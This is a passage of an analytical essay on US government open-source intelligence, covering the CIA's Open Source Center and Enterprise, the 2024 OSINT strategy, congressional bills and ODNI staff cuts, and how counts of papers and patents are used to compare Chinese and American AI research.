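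The Center's most contested success was its reporting on Egypt. Members of Congress blamed the CIA for missing the uprising of 2011. Naquin told Dozier that the Center had "predicted" that social media in places like Egypt could threaten the regime. He qualified this claim a few months later in NPR's *CIA Tracks Public Information For The Private Eye* (2012), saying "We didn't predict", but maintained that reports from April 2009 had described social media as a game changer and a threat to the regime. He said colleagues overlooked the reports partly because many dismissed social media as "just chatter".

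The second version is more believable but less impressive. In Ryan and Keeley's terms, the Center had given a kind of strategic warning without a date. A statement that social media could threaten a government was also unlikely to turn out false, and analysts could have said the same of many countries that had no revolution. But if colleagues did ignore the reports because of their sources, that supports the WMD Commission's complaint about analysts' attitudes.

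Scholars had made that complaint too. Amy Sands, whose 2005 essay the Congressional Research Service quoted at length in 2008, wrote that many analysts "trust only classified information". She suggested that analysts get a psychological benefit from secrets, that of belonging to an exclusive club, and that they may put too much confidence in secret reports because they assume someone has vetted them. Her essay came out the year the Center opened, so it describes a problem the Center inherited, but the problem lasted. In 2007 Jardines called the culture of the intelligence community by far his biggest challenge, and said that a higher classification "just makes it harder to disseminate" a report. That same year, Naquin told retired CIA officers that some colleagues still wondered why he was sitting at the same table.

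Bias doesn't explain every failure to use open sources. India's nuclear tests in May 1998 surprised Washington, although the party that had just won power had said publicly that it would exercise the nuclear option. Senator Moynihan reportedly remarked that it took no spies to read what Indian leaders said and take it seriously. The Congressional Research Service reviewed the public record and found it mixed, even misleading. The party's manifesto had seemed less committed, the new prime minister gave no timetable, and his defence minister suggested there was no need to test. An analyst with no bias against open sources could have read all of this and still not expected a test.

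The Congressional Research Service also found practical problems in 2008. Some analysts still had no internet access at their desks, and much of the Defense Department's open-source work went on in isolation from the Center. There was no accepted way to measure results, so managers counted website visits and items in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the president. The Service said Congress could request an analysis based only on open sources and compare it with one that used all sources. This would have repeated the Aspin-Brown Commission's experiment, ideally on more than one question, and would have been a much better test than counting website visits.

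Even the CIA seems to have had doubts about relying on the Center alone. It set up a separate unit, Open Source Works, whose language-trained analysts looked for new insights in public material. Jeffrey Richelson, a researcher at the National Security Archive, asked why the CIA needed this unit when it already housed the Center. When he requested the unit's charter, the CIA replied that the existence of such a record was classified. The CIA withdrew that answer in December 2011, calling it "an administrative error", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charter of Open Source Org is Classified, CIA Says* (2011).

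The Center's defenders had a reasonable case, and the most concrete part of it was the President's Daily Brief. Hayden said in 2008 that some sections of the brief came exclusively from open sources and carried the Center's stamp, according to Government Executive's *Clandestine world of intelligence-gathering turns to an open market for data* (2008). Dozier wrote three years later that the Center's analysis reached the brief in some form almost every day. This shows that senior officials used the work, but not that it changed any decision. Hayden may have been right that open sources were most valuable when combined with secret ones, and that the better the Center became, the less he could say about it, but outsiders can't check either claim.

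Naquin defended open-source work by questioning intelligence leaders' priorities. He told the CIA retirees that leaders who said their business was stealing secrets sounded like a football coach who thinks the mission is to pass the ball, when it is to win games. He answered the charge that a graduate student could do his analysts' work by saying that it was "much more than just doing a Google search". The Bangkok example supports him better than the media guides do.

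The Congressional Research Service set out a case for moving the Center from the CIA to the DNI's office. The move might protect the Center's money and staff from the CIA's other priorities, especially human intelligence. The 2006 directive had already restricted the CIA's use of the Center's budget, but some observers evidently didn't think that was enough. The move might also make it easier for the Center to help police and the FBI, since the law bars the CIA from law enforcement. The main drawback was that the DNI would have to duplicate administrative services the CIA already provided. In October 2015 the government instead put the Center, under a new name, into one of the CIA's directorates.

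## The Open Source Enterprise, the 2024 strategy and the bills in Congress, 2015–2026

On 1 October 2015 the CIA renamed the Open Source Center the Open Source Enterprise and put it in the new Directorate of Digital Innovation, as part of a wider reorganisation under John Brennan, then the CIA's director. According to FAS's *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)*, a CIA spokesman said the name reflected the broad scope of the work. The Enterprise remained the intelligence community's centre of expertise on open sources, and Brennan remained the functional manager for open-source intelligence.

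### What the DNI and the public lost

The Center had belonged to the DNI, so the 2015 move ended a formal link. The move probably mattered less than ODNI's decision in 2012 to rescind the 2006 directive that contained the Center's rules. An ODNI spokesman told FAS that the general directive on functional managers already gave the CIA director enough authority. But the 2006 directive had also protected the Center's budget from the CIA's other needs, and the general one did not. After 2012, the CIA director was supposed to promote open-source work across the government while running an agency that had other uses for the same funds.

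The public had also lost its access before the move. For decades FBIS and then the Center had offered subscribers translations and some analyses, but the CIA ended the service at the end of 2013. The agency's spokesman later said it did so because the feed cost too much to update and the internet had made open sources widely accessible. He added that the Enterprise had no plans to resume regular releases. The argument about the internet is only half convincing, because most American subscribers could not read the Chinese newspapers that anyone could open online by 2013. Machine translation has since solved much of that problem, but it can't supply the analyses.

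In 2019 the Enterprise decommissioned OpenSource.gov, the website through which the Center had shared material across the government. Officials outside the intelligence agencies depended on it most, because they had fewer other ways to get the material. In 2024 the intelligence agencies were still promising to find a way to deliver open-source reports to the rest of the government, which suggests that nothing had fully replaced the site.

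### The case for a separate agency

Former officials and academics had meanwhile begun to argue that the CIA was the wrong place for open-source work. Favere reviewed their proposals in 2024. Some wanted to pay outsiders to do the work. Jeffrey Stoff, a former CIA officer, was among those who proposed a government-funded consortium that would supply the agencies with research, tools and data. Others wanted to keep open-source work in the existing agencies but give it more money, better technology and more support from leaders.

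The most ambitious proposal was to create a new agency, but its supporters disagreed about whether it should join the intelligence community. Three former military intelligence officers, Mark Quantock, David Dillow and McDaniel Wicker, thought it should. Chris Rasmussen, an officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images, wanted to keep it out because he expected the community would always put classified programs first.

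Supporters of an independent open-source agency argue that agencies devoted to secrets undervalue public sources. Amy Zegart, a Stanford professor, and Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, argued in 2019 that keeping open-source work in the CIA was like keeping the air force within the army. They reasoned that an organisation favours its main mission, so open sources would never get enough attention or money at the CIA. Rasmussen similarly argued that when open-source and classified projects compete for the same agency's budget, the open-source projects usually lose, whereas an independent agency could spend its whole budget on unclassified work.

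Good evidence supports this premise. The WMD Commission found the same bias in 2005. In *The IC's New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described a more recent form of it. Agencies tell new analysts "don't chase CNN", meaning they shouldn't repeat a story the press has already reported. This is sensible advice about writing reports, but Harding thinks it has led agencies to undervalue open information as a whole.

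Favere replied that outright sceptics are now a quiet minority. In her experience, most colleagues think open sources are probably useful, but advocates, including her, have failed to explain how such sources would help with each mission. A new agency would face the same problem, since its reports would go to the same analysts. RAND researchers whom she cites found that agencies already treat open-source intelligence as a separate channel, when it should be a foundation for all analysis. A separate organisation might reinforce that habit. The researchers recommended that leaders keep telling staff that the work matters, develop new methods and train people in them.

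The funding argument for independence is also weaker than it first appears. According to CSIS, Congress has alternately funded and underfunded open-source work. A separate agency would not have to compete with the CIA's other priorities for money, but Congress would find a small agency with its own budget line easier to cut.

Supporters of a new agency also argue that classified networks hinder open-source work. Agencies built their systems to carry secrets to people with security clearances, using secure networks, printers, safes and bags. These protections are expensive and unnecessary for a translated newspaper article, and they keep it from officials who could use it but have no clearance. New software also faces more barriers on classified networks, as ODNI acknowledged in its 2024 strategy.

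The usual reply is that existing agencies can do more open-source work on unclassified networks. Harding suggested testing tools on these networks and then moving the best ones to classified networks. NGA's unclassified reporting project, Tearline, shows that a secret agency can produce such work. But Rasmussen, who led Tearline, concluded that open-source work needed independence, and his experience gives that view some weight.

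A better reply is that many of the people who use open-source material work on classified networks all day. Favere wrote that practitioners spend much of their time asking which formats and delivery systems will get the material to colleagues when they need it. A new agency would have to connect to the classified networks anyway, or its reports would sit in a system that many analysts seldom open. Someone with access to the secrets also has to compare open and secret collection, so that agencies don't risk an agent's life to learn something that was in a trade journal.

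The last premise is that the present arrangement keeps outside experts away. Rasmussen wanted an agency whose staff would not have to protect secrets as a condition of employment, so that it could hire people who can't get a clearance or don't want one. Stoff also pointed to a legal obstacle. Limits on what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans keep them from obtaining much commercial data, while companies face fewer limits. CSIS adds that large datasets seldom identify which records concern Americans, so agencies often can't remove those records and have been cautious about using the data.

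A new agency might not solve the legal problem. It would presumably have to follow the intelligence community's rules if it were part of that community. An agency outside it might escape some of those rules, but civil liberties groups already object when agencies buy personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. A consortium could use experts without clearances, and it would not require a new agency. The Open Source Center had also consulted outside experts while it was part of the CIA. But an agency can't share all its questions with outsiders, because the questions can reveal what it knows or fears.

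For tracking foreign AI, the argument about outside experts seems the strongest of these. Many of the people best able to test a Chinese model or judge a technical paper work at companies and universities, and few of them have reason to wait for a clearance. But this argument supports unclassified jobs and contracts at least as much as it supports a new agency.

Favere complained that the public debate ignored the questions that had divided her colleagues, including whether the discipline should centre on data analysis or on knowledge of languages, media, culture and history, and how much work the Enterprise should do on its data before other analysts could use it. Moving the Enterprise would not settle either question. Her own conclusion is less clear, because she called leaders' failure to settle the matter a healthy sign, given that nobody had shown that a particular solution was worth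 the cost, but then urged today's leaders to act forcefully and warned against half measures. She works for the CIA and published in its journal, so she is not a neutral judge, though the same issue carried an argument for a separate agency by William Usher, a retired CIA officer.

### The strategy of March 2024

The agencies chose to strengthen the existing arrangement. On 8 March 2024, ODNI and the CIA published *The INT of First Resort*, an open-source strategy for 2024 to 2026. According to CSIS, it was the work of the National Open Source Committee, which has a member from every intelligence agency and is chaired by the head of the Open Source Enterprise.

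The first of the strategy's four areas is buying and sharing data. The 18 organisations often pursue related goals, so several may pay for the same dataset, a problem Naquin had complained about in 2007. ODNI therefore wants a single catalogue of the public and commercial data they hold, shared platforms for using it, and regular reviews of whether each purchase is worthwhile. Common data labels matter because contractors use their own formats and their systems often don't work together.

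The second area is managing collection. The agencies would compare what they collect with what policymakers most need, find the gaps, and decide which agency should fill each one. They would also build a "new and improved" system that lets everyone see requests and collection efforts. The DNI's office had introduced OSCAR in 2008 for a similar purpose, so the need for a new system sixteen years later suggests technology was not the only obstacle.

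The third area is new tools. By early 2024 the CIA already had an AI system, like ChatGPT, that digested open-source material and helped analysts find the most important items, according to The Record's *ODNI releases new open-source intelligence strategy with limited details*. The strategy encourages more such work with companies and universities.

The fourth area is staff and tradecraft, including common training from beginner to expert level. It covers both officers who specialise in open sources and all-source analysts who use them. ODNI expects AI to help by summarising text and finding patterns, but wants training to cover its errors, including plausible claims that it makes up. ODNI also insists that officers will still need to know languages and cultures. That makes sense, because an analyst who can't read Chinese will struggle to notice when a fluent summary misstates a Chinese document.

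Responsibility is divided among several officials. The CIA director is functional manager but delegates the daily work to the head of the Open Source Enterprise. At ODNI, the OSINT Executive helps make policy and coordinate budget requests. A manager at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) does the equivalent job for military intelligence. ODNI hired Jason Barrett as OSINT Executive in October 2023, and Harding noted that he had limited power to direct or compel the agencies. She traced the arrangement to a compromise from ODNI's early days, when its designers wanted it to coordinate the agencies without copying their bureaucracies or taking away their powers.

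A footnote in the strategy is relevant to the dispute about a separate agency. A presidential order names the functional managers for human intelligence, signals intelligence and satellite imagery, but the DNI chose the one for open sources. A DNI could therefore presumably give the role to someone other than the CIA director without asking the president to change the order, which would be a much smaller step than creating a new agency.

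The published strategy contains no budget, no list of specific technologies to buy or build, and no targets. The agencies promised an annual action plan with milestones and measures. They said that speed of innovation would be "a critical measure of success", but didn't say how they would measure it. Useful measures could include the number of datasets that two or more agencies had each paid for, or the number of days between an analyst's request and a usable answer. Without a figure for 2024, outsiders can't tell whether anything improved by 2026.

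The Record criticized the six-page strategy for giving few details and not mentioning threats such as China or Russia. Harding agreed that the public version was thin, but thought it got the basics right. She considered a document that set priorities a necessary first step, and the agencies were also preparing a classified version. She particularly liked the emphasis on structured data, which she called boring, expensive and totally necessary, and urged Congress to pay for it.

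Favere notes that Harding was one of several authors involved in a CSIS task force who had recommended strengthening open-source work within the existing agencies. The task force's first chair, Avril Haines, later issued the strategy as DNI, so Harding was not an entirely detached reviewer. Her defence is reasonable for a first strategy, but the agencies had been trying to coordinate open-source work since at least 1992, and after three decades readers could fairly expect more than a list of priorities.

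### Title VI and its removal

In 2025 members of the House Intelligence Committee tried to turn parts of this program into law. They had formed a subcommittee on open-source intelligence that year, and DeepSeek's rise had given reformers a fresh example of missed public evidence. Title VI of the House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) had eleven sections:

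| Section | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| 601 | Defined open-source intelligence, publicly available information and commercially available information |
| 602 | Made the DNI name officials responsible for six areas, including training, technology, data and collection |
| 603 | Made the DNI name an official to oversee purchases of commercial data |
| 604 | Stopped agency heads from moving or cutting open-source money without the DNI's approval, except for small sums |
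| 605 | Added open-source spending and staff numbers to the budget documents for Congress |
| 606 | Created a compulsory course for everyone who collects public or commercial information |
| 607 | Made agencies delete such information about Americans if they had collected it incidentally |
| 608 | Made the DNI update three directives on analysis and sourcing |
| 609 | Required yearly audits of spending on public and commercial information |
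| 610 | Required quarterly briefings for Congress on purchases of commercial data |
| 611 | Required a study of how to meet other departments' open-source needs |

Section 602 would have repealed the 2004 open-source provision. It would have kept that provision's general duty in nearly the same words, but made named officials responsible for particular tasks. It would not have created an agency or taken the Enterprise away from the CIA.

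Section 604 was probably the most important change. It would have restored a version of the budget protection that disappeared with the 2006 directive, and extended it from the Center to every agency's open-source work. The DNI would also have had to evaluate how effective that work was. Together with the staff counts in section 605, this would have given Congress a regular account of how much the agencies spend on open sources and how many people do the work, which it apparently lacked.

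As a penalty, Section 608 would have frozen two per cent of the DNI's management account until the DNI confirmed certain updates and delivered a plan that Congress had already required in the fiscal 2024 act. The unclassified part of that account was $674.5 million, so the freeze would have covered at least $13.5 million. The committee was evidently still waiting for the earlier work, which is a reason to doubt that a new law would have produced quick results.

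The privacy rule in section 607 set no deadline, made no exceptions and did not explain what counted as incidental collection. If an analyst downloaded a Chinese AI paper with an American co-author, the agency might have to delete the American's name under a strict reading, even though the collaboration could be the most informative thing about the paper. A court or an agency lawyer might well read the rule more narrowly.

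In October 2025 a coalition of companies, professional groups and former officials wrote to the leaders of both intelligence committees in support of Title VI. They argued that recent AI systems let the agencies use large unclassified datasets for the first time. Defense One's *Industry groups push to keep open-source measures in annual intelligence bill* names Babel Street, ANDECO and Graphika among the signatories. Babel Street and ANDECO had a financial interest because they sell services based on public or commercial data. Kristin Wood, a former deputy director in the Open Source Center, also signed, and her support is harder to dismiss because she had helped run open-source work.

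The opposition came from inside the government. According to Defense One, NGA wanted an exemption, and a Senate aide said that the Defense Department as a whole and some other intelligence organisations were also opposed. The reporter was unsure why but suggested they might fear losing control of their missions, budgets or legal powers. A concern about budgets would be understandable, because section 604 of the bill would have limited every agency head's freedom to move money. NGA may also have objected because the audits and quarterly briefings could have covered some of its ordinary purchases, since commercial satellite images fit the bill's definition of commercially available information.

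The Senate's version had no matching provisions, so the two chambers had to negotiate over Title VI. The House committee had approved its bill on 10 September 2025 and sent it to the full House on 28 November, but Plural Policy's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* records no floor vote. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reports that Congress left the House's open-source reforms out of the final act. Opposition from the Defense Department is a plausible explanation, but the public record does not show who had the provisions removed.

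### The fiscal 2027 bills

The House Intelligence Committee again asks for detailed open-source budgets and the number of staff by program in its new bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced on 9 July 2026 as H.R. 9624. A new provision would have the agencies evaluate how AI could help them manage open-source collection. The committee also wants to reduce duplication, develop the workforce, and consider which services one agency could provide for all the others, as FBIS and the Center once did.

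The demand for budget figures may be harder to meet than it looks. The government asked for $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program for fiscal 2027 and publishes no breakdown, so outsiders don't know what share goes to open sources. Congress also has trouble tracking the spending. Intelligence agencies have had to produce audited financial statements since 2014, but only one has achieved a clean audit, Federal News Network reported. An agency that can't account for its total spending is unlikely to produce a reliable figure for open sources, particularly when all-source analysts do some of the open-source work alongside their other duties.

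Some parts of the House bill could make public research harder. One would enforce limits on the sensitive images that satellite companies with government contracts may release to the public. Researchers outside government use commercial images to study foreign data centres, so a broad definition of "sensitive" would deprive them of a valuable source. Another part would prohibit the intelligence agencies from funding universities with ties to certain organisations linked to China. There are counterintelligence reasons for such a rule, but it might exclude some of the China specialists whose help the 2024 strategy calls for.

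The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), by contrast, lists eleven sections on AI but no title on open-source intelligence. Most of the AI sections concern the agencies' own use of AI and the security of American models. One would require the DNI to analyse the risks of exporting AI technology at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants a licence. This would increase the need for knowledge of foreign AI programs, but the section does not specify where that knowledge should come from.

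The Senate bill would also shrink the DNI's role by repealing the legal basis for the intelligence community's chief data officer, innovation unit and foreign languages program, among others. The 2024 strategy relies on data officers to help coordinate purchases, and on officers who know foreign languages to judge the material. The DNI could keep these functions without a legal requirement, but they would be easier to cut. Another section could rule out some think tanks by barring the DNI's management account from paying for analytic collaboration by non-profit organisations that take money from foreign governments other than America's four closest intelligence partners.

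House members want the DNI to supervise open-source spending and training across the agencies, while senators want a smaller office with fewer legal duties. The Senate committee has a fair point that offices created by law can outlive their usefulness. But that point applies poorly to open-source work, because duplicate purchases and incompatible systems are problems between agencies, and no single agency has much reason to solve them.

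Both bills have cleared their committees. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) went to the full Senate on 20 May, and the committee published its explanatory report on 5 August. On 21 August Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, listed the House committee's voice vote as the latest action on H.R. 9624. A bill can stop at this stage and still influence the final law, because Congress often includes the year's intelligence act in a larger one, as it did for fiscal 2024. But the House's open-source provisions reached a similar point in 2025 and failed.

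### The Factbook and the DNI's office

In February 2026 the CIA closed the World Factbook, its free guide to the population, government, economy and geography of each country. The Factbook was of little use for following AI laboratories, but it was the agency's best-known public reference work, and teachers, journalists and researchers could cite it without a subscription. Readers can find many of the same figures from national statistical offices and international organisations, but they now have to choose between sources and reconcile different definitions themselves. The closure further reduced public access to what the CIA learns from open sources, which had already shrunk when the translation service ended in 2013.

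ODNI shrank that summer under Bill Pulte, the acting DNI, who had no previous experience in national security. In June his office fired six people and sent 45 others back to their home agencies. A source told CBS News that they had no tasks or only outdated ones (*ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*). But DiMolfetta reported in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (2026) that the cuts also reached coordination between the agencies and that a senior official went on leave.

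Pulte announced a third round of staff cuts on 10 July, after President Trump urged him to reduce the staff. He described the posts as redundant or non-critical but did not say how many he would cut, according to The Straits Times' *US acting spy chief announces new round of staff reductions* (2026). On 28 July, hours before the Senate voted on Jay Clayton's nomination as DNI, Pulte announced a 30 per cent staff reduction and said a fifth, "near final" round was under way, according to DiMolfetta's *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (2026).

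The cuts did not directly reduce the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, so its analysts could keep reading Chinese papers and procurement notices. The cuts posed a greater risk to the shared catalogue, the common standards and the effort to stop duplicate purchases, which all depend partly on ODNI. By November Clayton was trying to reverse some of the cuts and had asked some former staff to return, according to NBC News reporting quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

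The 2024 strategy expires at the end of 2026. The House Intelligence Committee's itemized list of open-source measures for fiscal 2027 does not mention a successor. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because the agencies can write a strategy without a new law and may classify it. If they publish one, the most useful addition would be the results of the annual action plans they promised in 2024.

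## Counting papers and patents, from the 2010s

During the Cold War, CIA staff used journals to compile a card index of Soviet scientific institutions. By the 2010s, databases listed millions of papers and each author's employer, so analysts could count a whole country's output in a field without reading the papers. Papers became one of the first kinds of public evidence that outsiders used to compare national AI programs, because they were easy to count and came from military institutes and universities as well as companies.

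### From papers to a ranking

An analyst must first decide which papers are about AI. Searching for keywords is the simplest method, but some keywords have more than one meaning. A "transformer" can be the design behind most modern language models or a piece of equipment in an electricity substation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, instead uses classifiers, programs that learn from examples to recognise AI papers. According to Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), CSET trained them on the subject tags of papers in arXiv, an online archive. The classifiers work only on papers with an English title or abstract.

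The analyst then has to divide the papers among countries. CSET's data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), credits a country with one full paper if any author works there (ETO, *Documentation*). The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, splits each paper equally among its authors (ASPI, *Methodology*, 2024). A paper with two authors in Beijing and one in Boston therefore adds one to each country's total at ETO, while ASPI gives China two-thirds of it and the United States one-third. Both go by the author's employer, so work by a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American.

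The choice matters because US and Chinese researchers collaborate so much. Their joint papers made up 24 per cent of each country's highly cited AI papers in 2019, according to the executive summary of a CSET study.

Most rankings also use citations, or references from later papers, as a rough measure of quality. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so ASPI and ETO both compare papers from the same year and pick out the most-cited tenth. This removes a lot of work that nobody used, but a paper that barely gets into the top tenth counts as much as the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

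Analysts can also use citations to define the fields. An algorithm groups papers that cite each other into clusters, and the analyst looks at which clusters a country dominates. CSET's map showed that China had a disproportionate share of the top papers in clusters on computer vision (getting machines to interpret images), surveillance and industrial uses. The United States had a disproportionate share in clusters on new deep-learning algorithms, including transformers, a difference that a single national total would have hidden.

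### FUSE and the search for emerging technologies

US intelligence agencies wanted to know what was about to become important, as well as who was publishing most. In September 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for them, announced a program called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE). IARPA (2011) wanted automated methods to continuously assess emerging technologies around the world from published papers and patents.

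The contractors were BAE Systems, Raytheon, SRI International and Columbia University. They planned to scan 30 years of technical, academic and trade literature in several languages, according to GovLoop's *Intel community operative builds electronic crystal ball*. The program manager, Dewey Murdick, had told prospective bidders in 2010 that IARPA was interested in "time-dependent, pattern-based indicators". Such methods identify terms that are new to the literature, keep appearing, and spread from one research group to others.

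Testing was one aim of IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)*, which criticized existing ways of spotting new technologies for their "limited systematic validation against real-world activities". *An indicator of technical emergence*, a paper that grew out of the program, presents a script that scores a topic for signs of emergence. Its developers improved the script through repeated rounds of testing. This is a good way to build a tool, but it provides only weak evidence that the tool can predict anything, because developers who already know which technologies succeeded can keep adjusting it until it picks them.

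A stricter test would give the system only the papers published before some past date, then count its false alarms as well as its successes. False alarms matter because few topics become important. In an invented example, 20 out of 1,000 topics will become important, and the system flags 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 65 topics, 16 of them correctly. An analyst would benefit from having 65 topics to read about instead of 1,000, but shouldn't tell a minister that any particular one is about to become important.

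IARPA later ran a program that came closer to a strict test, because nobody could tune its forecasts to outcomes that hadn't happened yet. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* describes a tournament that built on FUSE and produced public forecasts of hundreds of real events in science and technology.

FUSE also had a legacy in the public counts. Murdick helped devise ETO's Research Almanac, the source of the figures below. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Scientists Utilizing New Funding To Develop Computers* (2012) lists 1790 Analytics as a member of BAE's team, and the company now supplies some of ETO's patent data. In 2026 CSET began Project ATLAS, which uses language models to look for emerging areas of research.

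### Two counts of Chinese AI research

ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker ranks countries by their share of the most-cited 10% of papers in each of 74 technologies. The latest edition, published on 31 March 2026, covers papers from 2021 to 2025. China leads in 69 of the 74, according to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, an article in The Strategist, ASPI's own commentary site. One of its three new leads is in natural language processing (the field that includes language models), where the United States had been narrowly ahead.

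ASPI also gives four AI technologies a high "technology monopoly risk", twice as many as before. A technology gets this rating when the leading country has at least three times the research share of the runner-up and at least eight of the top ten institutions. Machine learning and advanced data analytics are new to the list. The other two are presumably computer vision and generative AI, which already had the rating in The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025).

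"Monopoly" is an odd word for a lead in published papers, since anyone can read them and use the ideas. ASPI uses it to warn about who may dominate the technology later. It says plainly that the tracker measures research effort, not a country's current technological level, but someone who reads only the headline could easily miss that.

ETO's count covers only English-language papers from 2019 to 2024. A third source is Stanford University's AI Index, whose 2026 edition looked at the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, according to China Services Info's *Report affirms China's AI rise*.

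| Measure | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2019–2024 | 459,932 | 261,681 | ETO |
| Papers in the most-cited tenth | 59,577 | 43,026 | ETO |
| Computer vision papers | 201,008 | 62,601 | ETO |
| Language-model papers | 37,377 | 19,925 | ETO |
| Citations per language-model paper | 37.3 | 80.3 | ETO |
| Top 100 AI papers of 2024 | 41 | 46 | China Services Info |

The United States compares better with China on more selective measures. China has 1.8 times as many AI papers as the United States and 1.4 times as many in the most-cited tenth, but slightly fewer in the top 100. In 2021 the United States had 64 of the top 100 and China had 33, so China is gaining there too.

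China has nearly twice as many papers on language models as the United States, but the average American paper has more than twice as many citations. Multiplying the number of papers by the average citations per paper gives roughly 1.6 million citations for American papers and 1.4 million for Chinese ones.

Changes between editions are hard to interpret. ETO's *The state of global AI research*, an earlier edition of the same count, reported that 36 per cent of the most-cited papers had American authors and 31 per cent had Chinese authors. The figures are now 24 and 33 per cent. American research is unlikely to have declined that fast. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the project had meanwhile improved its data on authors' employers and expanded its classification of fields, which may explain some of the American fall.

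### Did the tracker see DeepSeek coming?

On 30 January 2025, days after news of DeepSeek's progress caused a sharp fall in American technology shares, ASPI published *Could've seen it coming*, which argued that the advance was foreseeable from the tracker. Between 2019 and 2023, Chinese institutions had produced 36.5 per cent of the highly cited research in machine learning, compared with 15.4 per cent for American ones. Tsinghua University, where several of DeepSeek's key researchers had studied, ranked second in the world in machine learning and third in natural language processing.

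A reader of ASPI's tracker could not have picked out DeepSeek. *ASPI's two-decade Critical Technology Tracker* (Wong Leung, Robin and Cave, 2024) was the current edition when the company became famous. No company from mainland China ranked among the top 20 institutions in any of its 64 technologies, and its discussion of natural language processing doesn't mention DeepSeek.

ETO's list of the ten companies with the most AI papers doesn't include DeepSeek, OpenAI or Anthropic. It does include State Grid, China's electricity network operator, which has more papers than Meta. Counting papers is evidently a poor way to find the companies that build the best language models in China or the United States.

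The tracker also gave no date. China's yearly share of highly cited machine-learning papers overtook America's in 2017, so anyone who took that as a warning would have waited more than seven years. In natural language processing, which is much closer to what DeepSeek does, the United States was still slightly ahead, with 24.8 per cent of highly cited papers to China's 24.1.

ASPI explains in its own report why a lead in research doesn't show whether a country is ahead in capability. China produced 63 per cent of the highly cited research on advanced aircraft engines in 2019–2023, nine times the share of the next country, and ASPI reads this as an effort to catch up with the United States. Taiwan ranked only seventh for research on advanced chips while making about 90 per cent of them. In batteries and drones, however, China leads in both research and products.

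The likelihood ratio for ASPI's evidence was probably not much above 1. China led in 57 of the 64 technologies, so it would very likely have led in machine learning whether or not a Chinese company was about to come close to the best American models. ASPI didn't predict that one would, either. In August 2024 it described the best language models as evidence of American strength, and the rise of Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as part of an effort to catch up.

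ASPI had found a large pool of skilled researchers. Anyone who believed in 2024 that China lacked the people to build a first-rate model should have changed their mind after reading the tracker. But ASPI's evidence better supported the claim that a Chinese success shouldn't have been a shock than the claim that this one was foreseeable.

### Bonuses, self-citation and computer vision

For years, Chinese universities paid researchers bonuses for papers in journals listed in Web of Science, the database ASPI uses, until the government told them to stop in 2020. Bonuses give researchers a reason to split one result into several papers, which raises the count without any gain in skill. Counting only the most-cited tenth of papers removes many of these, but it creates a new incentive to collect citations.

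Researchers often cite their own earlier work and that of their colleagues, and ASPI counts these citations. Zhang (2023) objected in *Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality* that this gives large organisations a noticeable advantage. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which comes first in many of ASPI's rankings, has about 113 institutes whose staff can cite one another. The objection is plausible, but Zhang doesn't show how large the effect is. ASPI could measure it by recalculating its rankings without citations from an author's own institution, and then without those from the author's own country. If China's share of machine-learning research hardly changed, the objection would be much weaker.

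*China accounts for over half of world's hot papers* (Xinhua, 2025) reports that a Chinese government institute ranked China second to the United States in highly cited papers across all of science, a lower position than ASPI gives it. Both results could be right, because ASPI covers only selected technologies over the past five years.

Computer vision inflates China's lead in AI papers. It accounts for about 44 per cent of China's AI papers in ETO's count and 24 per cent of America's. If all of those papers are also in the AI totals, removing them cuts China's lead from 1.8 times the American count to 1.3 times. The total for AI is therefore a poor guide to research on language models. But China's lead is even larger when only language-model papers are counted.

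Other errors make China look weaker than it is. ETO's database contains relatively few Chinese-language papers, because Chinese policies have made them hard to obtain, and ETO leaves those papers out of these counts. ETO warns readers not to draw definitive conclusions about China's total research output from the counts.

### Patents

Patent counts have worse problems than paper counts, although patents seem closer to real products. Chinese local governments long subsidised patent applications, so an applicant could profit from filing one for an invention nobody wanted. Analysts try to limit the inflation by counting patent families, which group all the applications for a single invention. This prevents double counting, but the total still includes worthless inventions.

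CSET has also assigned patents to the country where the applicant files them, which may not be where the inventor works, according to Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025). A patent that an American company files in China would therefore count for China. Patent data also become available later than data on papers, a serious drawback in a field where the best models change every few months.

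Citations can help separate useful patents from the rest. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap*, drawing on the AI Index, reported that American patents receive more than half of all citations to AI patents. CIW infers that later inventions build more on American work, which may be true. But it also reports that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones much less. Some of that difference may reflect American law, which requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier work that they know about.

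Even a careful patent count can lag years behind research. In aircraft engines, China passed the United States in highly cited papers in 2011, but the United States filed more patent families than China each year until 2019. An analyst who relied on patents would have noticed China's effort about eight years later than one who read the journals.

### When companies stop publishing

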